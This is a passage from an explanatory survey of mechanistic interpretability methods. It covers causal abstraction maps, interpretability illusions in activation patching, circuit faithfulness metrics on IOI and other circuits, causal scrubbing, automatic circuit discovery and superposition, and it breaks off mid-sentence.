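Sutter and colleagues first tested a small three-layer network on the same–different task. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell sharply at the third layer when they used a rotation, but it was nearly perfect at every layer when they used a non-linear map. The apparent evidence about where the network stores its two same–different results therefore depended on the choice of map. Their most complex map scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights. The exception was an algorithm that merely copies the first object to an intermediate variable, for which IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the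 limited capacity of their maps, because the information did seem to be in the activations.

The paper also tests Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the sentence has the form "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size, even though only the models with 160 million parameters or more learn the task when trained. The largest model began to learn it around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start of training, while a rotation's score rose roughly as the model improved at the task.

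These experiments go further than the theorem because an untrained model does not solve the task, which violates the fifth assumption. The map must have learned the task itself. It was not just memorising sentences, since the scores come from test examples it had not seen in training. But it failed a harder test, with low IIA when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences.

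### Is the result a problem?

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, under a loose enough definition of implementation, an ordinary physical object implements almost any computation, because one can always map its states onto the computation's steps. Many philosophers hoped that requiring a match under interventions would rule out such mappings. Geiger, Harding and Icard read the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger argument of the same kind, because it holds even under that requirement.

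They accept the conclusion but deny that it matters much. In a minimal sense the network implements all those algorithms, and anyone who has the map can control the network exactly as each algorithm predicts. But saying that a network implements an algorithm explains little by itself. We nearly always want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases we have not tried, and most of these maps are useless for that. If we use the same–different algorithm to explain how a child can tell whether two shapes match in the way that two faces match, we expect the child to manage with arrows as well. A map that works only for the names in its training data does not support such predictions about new names.

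Geiger, Harding and Icard also remark that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps hard to learn. That is true only of the algorithm that copies the first object, so difficulty of learning offers little protection. Generalisation is the better defence, and there is some evidence that it works. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and others, which used only linear maps, where locating a model's variables for a task helped to predict whether it would still succeed on a variant. In one example, a question about whether a price lies between two bounds was switched to another currency.

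Restricting researchers to linear maps blocks the proof, but it relies on the assumption that networks encode variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear map, though other researchers have found features that take up several dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps combine unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researcher was looking for. In one of its tests, a more flexible map, combining a rotation with a further linear step, found a pathway through which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper adds that such a find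 does not prove the real variable is absent, since the model might encode it non-linearly, and recommends more expressive maps on harder tasks, where simple methods fail.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that even a single straight direction can mislead, using a network with three hidden units that copies its input. On input x, the units hold (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, so it equals x.

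The third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *causally disconnected*. The second is *dormant*: changing it would affect the output, but it is zero on every input. Patching either of these two units on its own doesn't change the output.

Patching along the diagonal between the first two units does change the output. Take a base of 1, with units (1, 0, 1), and a source of 5, with units (5, 0, 5). The unit vector along the diagonal is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (2, 2, 0). The patched units are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. The disconnected first unit differs by 4 between the two runs, and patching along the diagonal adds half of that difference to the dormant second unit, which changes the output.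 A researcher who saw only the result would think that the diagonal carries the signal.

Transformers have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's output matrix reduces 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues argue that when two components pass a feature along the residual stream, any MLP between them probably contains a direction that appears to carry it.

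They looked for one in the IOI circuit. The MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0) lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads but contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They used DAS to find the best single direction for the position signal in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. Then they patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the names:

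| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% would wipe out the model's average preference for the right name, and a larger fall reverses it. Without its disconnected part, the direction in the MLP loses most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream loses very little. Copying the MLP direction also has a far larger effect than copying the whole MLP activation that contains it, which would be very odd if the MLP carried the signal. Copying the whole activation leaves the dormant part at an ordinary value, so the extra pathway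 stays off.

Other researchers had found that a small change to one layer's weights could alter a fact that a language model states, even when that layer did not seem to store the fact. The same geometry may explain this. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so an edit can also work by switching on a dormant pathway.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Activations naturally vary along directions that have no effect on later layers, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. They think a direction like the one in the MLP reveals something about the network's latent structure.

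Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is that the test for the illusion would also classify good directions as illusory. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit, (0, 0, 1), is the faithful direction. Subtracting its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch with this remainder alone, from a source of 5 into a base of 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. They conclude that the faithful direction would be an illusion by the standard of Makelov and colleagues.

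This example depends on the length of the remainder. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the original code rescales the remainder to that length. With this rescaling, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes, which weakens their case, although they say it strengthens it. The misleading diagonal also passes, because only one direction can affect the network's single output, and removing the disconnected part turns almost every direction into that one. The toy network therefore can't support either side's view of the test.

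Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of answers, and they would treat an IIA that low as a failure to find anything, since they see values around 85% in their own work on a larger model. They also distrust the fall in logit difference as a measure, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the logit difference by about half without changing the model's behaviour. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues insist on separate training and test examples, because many directions can make a model repeat one particular answer.

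Makelov and colleagues anticipated the complaint about the low flip rate. Several components usually contribute to the same signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by nearly half is important, and three such components would change the answer. The complaint also doesn't explain the oddest result in the table, which is that one direction in the MLP has a larger effect than the whole MLP. GPT-2 small does not use this MLP to keep track of the names on ordinary sentences, but it is possible to push the model towards the wrong name through it, although the push is usually too weak to change the answer.

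Both teams agree about the residual stream. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found an IIA of about 70% after layer 8, compared with 11% before it, so most of the signal enters the stream in that layer. When they searched the layer's attention heads individually, each scored 0%. The two S-Inhibition Heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in this layer mattered most but scored less than 20% together, and the score kept rising as the team added more heads. An explanation that attributes the signal entirely to those two heads is too coarse, because it doesn't specify directions, and too narrow, because it leaves out other heads that contribute.

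### Activations that no input produces

The misleading diagonal and the maps in the theorem both involve activations that the network never produces on its own. In the three-unit network, the patch produced the activations (3, 2, 1), although the middle unit is zero on every input. The maps in the theorem's proof likewise send mixed codes to patterns that the network never uses. By contrast, swapping S in the two-neuron example gave a = 15 and b = 15, the same values the network computes on the input (4, 5, 3), where S is 9 and z is 3. Patching gives much better evidence about how the network normally works when some input could have produced the patched activations.

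*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found, across a wide range of methods, that patched activations often leave the network's natural distribution. Sometimes this is harmless, but in other cases the patch activates hidden circuits, which can make a wrong hypothesis look confirmed. The paper proposes adding a penalty when training an alignment to keep patched activations closer to natural ones. A version that targets the subspace carrying the variable also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks.

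*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) argues that the original penalty reduces the overall divergence without targeting the harmful part. Researchers also had no way to check such a remedy, because nobody knows which patches are misleading in a real network. The paper provides cases where the misleading patches are known and uses them to score detection methods.

*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, which score the responses of other models, already includes a simpler check. It records the mean and spread of each component's activations on ordinary inputs, then measures how far a patched activation lies from that mean, in units of the usual spread. By default, it flags any distance above 2. But in a space of 768 dimensions, an ordinary activation from a bell-shaped distribution lies about 28 units from the mean, so a threshold of 2 makes sense only for components with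 very few dimensions or after rescaling.

The library then labels a flagged patch harmless if it has little effect on the output and pernicious if it has a large one. But a correct patch should also have a large effect. Swapping the true S into an unusual context might produce an activation outside the recorded range and still change the answer for the right reason, and we can't tell that case from a dormant pathway by the size of the effect.

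## Activation-patching tests of circuits

Researchers often make a more modest claim than that a network runs a particular algorithm. They claim that a certain set of components carries out a behaviour, and they test this by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. For tasks with one right and one wrong answer, the usual score is the share of the logit difference (LD) that the circuit recovers:

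$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

The score is the logit difference when only the circuit works normally, divided by the logit difference in the intact model. For the IOI circuit this gives 3.10/3.56, or 87%. A negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. A score above 100% is also a mismatch, because the circuit's logit difference is then larger than the full model's.

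### Six choices

The formula does not specify how to ablate the rest of the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) broke the procedure into six choices. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs, separate queries, keys and values, neurons, features | Heads |
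| Component type | Node, edge or branch | Node |
| Ablation value | Zero, noise, mean or resampled | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Set | The circuit or everything outside it | Everything outside |

A circuit's granularity is the type of component it is made of, which determines how far each ablation spreads. Ablating a *node* replaces a head's output for every later component that takes it as input. Ablating an *edge* replaces it for only one of those components, which is possible because the residual stream is a sum and a researcher can swap a single term. Ablating a *branch* changes one complete path from input to output. Branches are the most precise option, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is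 often infeasible.

The ablation value determines what information is removed. Setting an activation to zero removes everything it carried, although zero has no special meaning for most components. Zeros and random noise can also push the model far from its ordinary activations. Mean ablation uses the average activation over a set of reference sentences, and resampling uses the activation from one of them. Both remove only what varies between those sentences, so on IOI they preserve the contribution of a component that only helps the model predict that a name comes next.

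The last two choices combine into four tests. Ablating the circuit in a clean run should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything else should preserve it. Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run should bring the behaviour back, and restoring everything else should not. Ablating everything else and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is sufficient, but they are not equivalent. If a researcher restores a circuit's heads in a corrupted run, the clean signal can leave those heads along connections outside the circuit. If she instead corrupts every edge outside the circuit in a clean run, the signal can travel only through the circuit.

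### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues applied these variations to the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of edges at particular token positions but scored it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at those positions, which is the test closest to the original claim, the median score was well over 100%. In the intact model, something outside the circuit apparently weakens the preference for the right name.

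Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. With mean ablation, the score rose steadily as the set of reference sentences grew, and it was higher for sentences in which the repeated name comes first.

A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing its logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, which here gives 2/2.25, or 89%. If we compute a percentage for each sentence and then average, we get (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

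Scores also varied widely between sentences. The interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) reached about 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent. These outliers are no great concern, because they probably arise when the model itself barely prefers either name and the formula divides by a number close to zero. The wide interquartile range is more concerning, because it means that the circuit overshoots on some ordinary sentences and undershoots on others, and part of its good average comes from these errors cancelling out.

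### When the ablation defines the task

Choosing between these tests would be easier if we knew the right circuit in advance. We do know it for models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such program computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x's. The resulting model has two layers with one attention head each, and it does not use the first head or the second MLP.

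One connection runs directly from the input to the second layer's head, and the model uses only the information it carries about each token's position. This information is the same in every input, so resampling replaces it with an identical copy and the connection seems irrelevant. Zero ablation erases it, which makes the connection seem essential.

An earlier evaluation of three automatic circuit-finding methods had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit. But the methods searched by resampling or an approximation to it, so they appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges that matter under resampling and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. They found that all three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

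Neither answer key is wrong, because whether to include the connection depends on whether the researcher counts keeping track of positions as part of the task. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, and mean ablation if the researcher only wants to know how the model picks the right name. Woodward's conditional irrelevance also depends on such choices, since a detail is irrelevant only to a chosen effect and over a chosen range. Choosing an ablation method fixes both the effect and the range, often without the researcher noticing.

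### Causal scrubbing

A recovery score tests only the claim that nothing outside the circuit matters, not claims about what the parts inside it do. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues give an algorithm for testing a fuller hypothesis, which specifies what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it. Redwood Research's series of posts on the method, *Causal Scrubbing*, explains the central idea that such a hypothesis implies which activations one can resample without changing the behaviour. The researcher makes all those replacements and checks whether the behaviour persists.

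If the S-Inhibition Heads pass on only which name repeats and where it first appeared, we can replace their outputs with those from any other sentence that matches on both, and the model should do just as well. This is in effect an experimental test of conditional irrelevance. It would expose the exception in the two-neuron network, where a researcher who believes that only the sum matters would swap (5, 5) for (8, 2) and see the output change from 10 to −10, provided some input in the data produces (8, 2).

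Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to refine its account of how a small language model continues repeated text, and to study a model that classifies sequences of parentheses. Causal scrubbing treats each path through the network separately, so the computation it requires grows exponentially, as it does for branch ablation. Geiger (2025) shows that causal scrubbing, like circuit analysis and activation patching, fits within causal abstraction.

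### Three tests that most circuits fail

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three statistical tests:

- *Equivalence.* The circuit should score higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower. The researchers allowed anything from 40% to 60% of inputs.
- *Independence.* Once the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
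- *Minimality.* Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers had added to the circuit.

The tests covered two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern, for example by completing "Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley". The docstring circuit names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

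| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The only trained circuits to pass any test came from toy transformers. Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three.

These verdicts are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem. The equivalence test depends only on whether the circuit or the model scored higher, not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference was lower by 0.01 on every sentence would fail, while one that was far too high on half the sentences and far too low on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the data did not reveal a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss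 one.

Shi and colleagues found that the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so the circuits clearly captured something real about the model. But they also included unnecessary edges, since about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

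Their results for ablating the circuit itself were stranger. On the IOI and greater-than tasks, replacing the circuit's activations with those from sentences with a few changed tokens did more damage than ablating the entire model in the same way. This did not happen with zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit's quality, because that damage partly depends on which sentences supply the replacement activations.

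### The inputs on which circuits fail

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for a circuit's worst inputs instead of its average. They combined 1,000 clean inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones, ran a circuit on all million pairs, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the full model's. A divergence of 0 means identical predictions.

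| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Many of the IOI circuit's worst failures involved romantic objects (a kiss or a necklace). One plausible explanation is that parts of GPT-2 small outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts but active in romantic ones. The sentences in the dataset mention only eight objects, so other objects may well cause failures too. In seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst cases, the corrupted input was the same function, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean function had no such parameter.

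The greater-than circuit performed much better. Its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases, and the large divergences arise because the clean and corrupted years can allow very different completions. If the clean year ends in 94, very few completions are valid, and if the corrupted year ends in 01, nearly all are, so the predictions for the two years will differ greatly even if the model and the circuit both work as researchers believe.

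This test is harsher than the ones the circuits were designed for. The original IOI data paired sentences that differed only in their names, but here the object and the place could change as well, so the ablated parts of the network could introduce information about a different situation. It may be unfair to count some of the failures against a circuit that was meant only to explain how the model chooses between two names. The failures still matter for predicting what the model does with new sentences, because the object and the place will vary in ordinary use.

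### Searching for circuits automatically

Testing every component by hand is practical for 144 heads but not at a finer grain in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one takes a separate forward pass. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once with two forward passes and one backward pass:

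$$\text{estimated effect} = \big(n_{\text{corrupted}} - n_{\text{clean}}\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

Here n is a component's activation, L is the measure of the model's behaviour, and the gradient comes from the clean run. The formula assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation.

That assumption can hide important components in two ways. First, if a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in its query has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change would redirect the head entirely. Second, a component's effects along different routes can nearly cancel. If its direct effect on the output is 1.00 and its indirect effect through later layers is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10%, as −0.99, reduces the estimated total to 0.01, so the component looks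 ten times less important than it is. Kramár and colleagues correct for both problems. They also propose patching random groups of the components that the search rejected, which puts a statistical limit on the size of any effects still missed.

The 2025 MIB benchmark compares automatic circuit-finding methods. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report that a version of EAP-IG, which scores edges using gradients, has the best average performance on it, with similar methods close behind. In their own experiments they preferred ACDC, an older and slower method that removes an edge if resampling it changes the output by less than a set threshold. On a copying task in four models, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2–15%. A method's average rank on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide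 to whether its circuit for another task is good.

### Backup heads and missed causes

Backup heads sometimes take over from ablated ones, as in the IOI circuit. Researchers call this *self-repair* or the *hydra effect*. When it happens, ablating a component measures its contribution minus what other components add to compensate. If a head normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference and its backups add 1.8 once it is ablated, the measured effect is 0.2.

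Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown it, Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Philosophers call this *preemption*, and backup heads are an example. Mueller expects ordinary ablations to find the main component, after which researchers can ablate it and look for the backup. This works only if the backup compensates imperfectly, because perfect compensation would hide the main component too.

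If two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, the breaking is *overdetermined*. The same happens in a network when two components are active and a third needs only one of them, so a researcher who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither of the two matters. Ablating both would reveal them, but the researcher doesn't know in advance which pair to try, and GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

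Mueller recommends activating components as well as ablating them. This generalises Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to use both noising and denoising. Testing on more varied inputs should also help, because two components that do the same thing on one narrow task may behave differently on other inputs.

It is unclear how often this happens. Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing any one makes a measurable difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that several parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer at once during step-by-step reasoning. This is close to overdetermination, but would qualify only if each pathway were sufficient without the others.

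Mueller argues that when searches based on single ablations miss redundant causes, the omissions may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, these searches will consistently overlook those kinds. That would be a problem even for someone willing to miss a few causes because there are so many components to search.

Circuit searches can also miss the steps that lead to an important component. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, which makes the hiker duck and so survive. But the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. In the same way, one head can strongly affect a second head that strongly affects the output, even though ablating the first head leaves the output unchanged. A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output will drop the first head.

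Mueller examined a previously identified circuit that Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led to that feature. Mueller ran the same search with the feature's activation as the target and found earlier features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. The original circuit was a fair account of what determined the output, but it did not explain how the model recognised the sequence.

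### Many circuits for one task

Redundancy also means that several circuits may pass the same test. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe an experiment by Méloux and others, who trained small networks on logical functions and listed every explanation that met the usual criteria. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. A single network also matched several algorithms under interventions. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

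Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in real language models, five from the Pythia family with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the same five words again, and the model had to copy the target as the next word. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from all four together. They ran ACDC three times on each model in each condition, with fresh prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

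The circuits showed some signs of specialisation. In four of the five models, circuits for rarer words were consistently larger, and circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. But the difference in overlap was about the size of the variation between repeated runs. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges for a given band appeared in all three runs.

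Despite this, the circuits were nearly interchangeable. When a circuit from one run was tested on another run's prompts, its accuracy was between 99% and 102% of its original level. To compare bands, the researchers started with a common core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. In the largest model, adding the remaining edges of one band's circuit raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others, whereas adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy of a full circuit, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unstable. Patching activations from one band into another also gave an interchange intervention accuracy of at least 94% in the four larger models.

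To check whether these tests could detect real specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule required copying from the prompt, and the other required recalling an answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In these models, the edges specific to one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other rule, as expected if the circuits were specialised.

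Several routes through a network can do the same job, and ACDC keeps some and discards others. Small differences between prompts can change which ones it keeps. If two searches return different circuits, researchers should therefore test each circuit on the prompts used to find the other before concluding that the model uses two mechanisms.

### Keeping a component or keeping a connection

Most studies test a circuit more leniently than its diagram suggests. If the diagram has even one edge leaving a head, they let that head send its normal output everywhere. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *source-level* evaluation. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the connections in the circuit.

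They compared the two evaluations on the common core, the edges that appeared in all five conditions. In the smallest model, accuracy was 22 percentage points higher under source-level evaluation. In the largest, it was 85 points higher, at about 97% instead of about 12%. Someone who used only the source-level test would have concluded that the core explained the copying behaviour almost completely, when most of the performance came from connections outside it.

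The finer test does not always give the lower score. On IOI, Miller and colleagues found higher recovery when they ablated edges than when they ablated nodes. The extra connections help the model copy words, but on IOI they apparently make the right name less likely. The measures also differ, since the recovered logit difference can exceed 100% and accuracy cannot. In both studies, the test used a different unit from the explanation, and this mismatch changed the score substantially.

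### Below the level of the connection

Bayat Makou and colleagues did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or inside components. Two circuits that are interchangeable as sets of edges could still pass different information along those edges.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found such a difference in the IOI task. Its method traces a separate circuit for each prompt. To identify the directions along which earlier components influence a head's attention, it removes the signals along those directions one at a time until the head no longer attends to the token in question.

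In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. Both groups relied on the same Name Mover Head, but it received very different signals in each. When the repeated name comes first, four heads mark the other name as the second item in a pair, and the Name Mover Head responds to that mark. When the repeated name comes second, the right answer is the first item, so the model must rely on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive. The split may help explain why the original circuit scored differently on the two orders. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence instead.

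The head-level explanation "the Name Mover Head copies the right name" is true for both name orders, but it omits that the head finds the name in two different ways. Someone would need to know this to predict how the model handles a sentence where one of those ways fails.

### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

Locating a behaviour can also be ambiguous outside transformers. Mamba-2 language models have no attention and carry a compressed state from one token to the next. Gates control how strongly each token overwrites the state, and a head is a group of channels that share a gate. Some gates respond especially strongly to boundaries such as the start of a text, which resembles the attention sinks in transformers.

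Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, used two criteria to identify the heads that respond to the start of a text in a model with 2.7 billion parameters. One selected specialised heads, which do not respond to other kinds of boundary. The other selected the 254 heads with the strongest response. The two sets had only 13 heads in common. Ablating the specialised heads raised the model's loss on the first few tokens by 1.70 nats more than ablating random sets of the same size, and ablating the most responsive heads raised it by 2.40 nats more. In a smaller model, the figures were 0.81 and 3.22.

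The shared heads did not account for all of this. Jiang and Zhang removed them from both sets and tested the remaining heads on two kinds of token in each of the two models. In all four cases, at least one of the reduced sets still had a clear effect. The heads' response to boundaries was also a poor guide to how they affect the output. Disturbing the gate signal that had identified the specialised heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

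Jiang and Zhang's result shows a different kind of non-uniqueness from the one in Pythia. Each of the Pythia circuits could do most of the task on its own, so they were alternatives. Jiang and Zhang showed that the model performs worse when either set of heads is removed, which would also happen if the two sets were parts of a single mechanism. Their result does rule out inferring that a set of heads is the whole mechanism because it responds strongly and the model performs worse without it.

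### What a good score establishes

A high recovery score supports the claim that a circuit is sufficient. On inputs like those tested, replacing the signals outside the circuit with signals from the reference inputs leaves the model's average preference for the right answer about the same. The IOI circuit's 87% score is good evidence that its 26 heads can carry most of the information about which name to choose, given working MLPs and a context that calls for a name. Random circuits do not match this result, and each of the 75 Pythia circuits likewise outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size.

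Ablating the circuit itself supports a claim of necessity, but only for the circuit as a whole. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed any one of their 75 circuits, the model got at most one of 225 prompts right. Yet in the largest model, two circuits typically shared less than 40% of their combined edges. Removing such different circuits can have the same effect because every circuit contains some edges that the model needs. To find these edges, the researchers recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which also raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

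Researchers can also replace an average with a statistical bound on rare failures. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many samples this takes. Draw n independent inputs, measure the divergence between circuit and model on each, and sort the results. To bound the true p-th percentile, take the value at a slightly higher percentile of the sample, p + ε. The probability that this value is high enough is

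$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)\,n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\big)$$

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution. With ε = 0.005, it takes 1,049 inputs to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 inputs if ε is 0.0005. That is affordable for a small model, but it still allows one input in a thousand to exceed the bound by any amount, and it applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

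## Superposition, learned features and what they leave out

One Name Mover Head can receive quite different signals depending on the order of the names, so an explanation in terms of heads leaves out what the heads pass to one another. Neurons are a natural finer unit to try, but if the superposition hypothesis is right, a network's concepts correspond to overlapping directions rather than single neurons. This idea led many researchers to look for these directions instead of interpreting individual neurons.

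### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts: cats, bridges and tax. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$c_{\text{cats}} = (1,\,0), \quad c_{\text{bridges}} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad c_{\text{tax}} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

If a text is about cats, the layer's activation is (1, 0). A later layer can check for a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction. The result is 1 for cats but −0.5 for bridges and tax, although neither is present. This *interference* is the cost of fitting three directions into two dimensions. A ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, removes it when only one concept is present:

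| Concepts present | Activation | Readings (cats, bridges, tax) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cats and bridges | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two of the three concepts are present, each appears at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once, which is plausible for language because most concepts are irrelevant to most sentences. Any one pair of concepts also interferes very little in a larger layer, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of around 1/√768, or 0.036.

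Neither neuron stands for a concept here. The first is positive for cats and equally negative for bridges and tax, so its value cannot distinguish bridges from tax. The three directions do separate the concepts, but the two activations alone cannot determine the strengths of all three. The directions add up to zero, so cats at strength 1 gives the same activations as cats at 3, bridges at 2 and tax at 2. Choosing between these readings requires an extra assumption, usually that as few concepts as possible are active.

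### Training a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds this assumption into its training. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write its general form as

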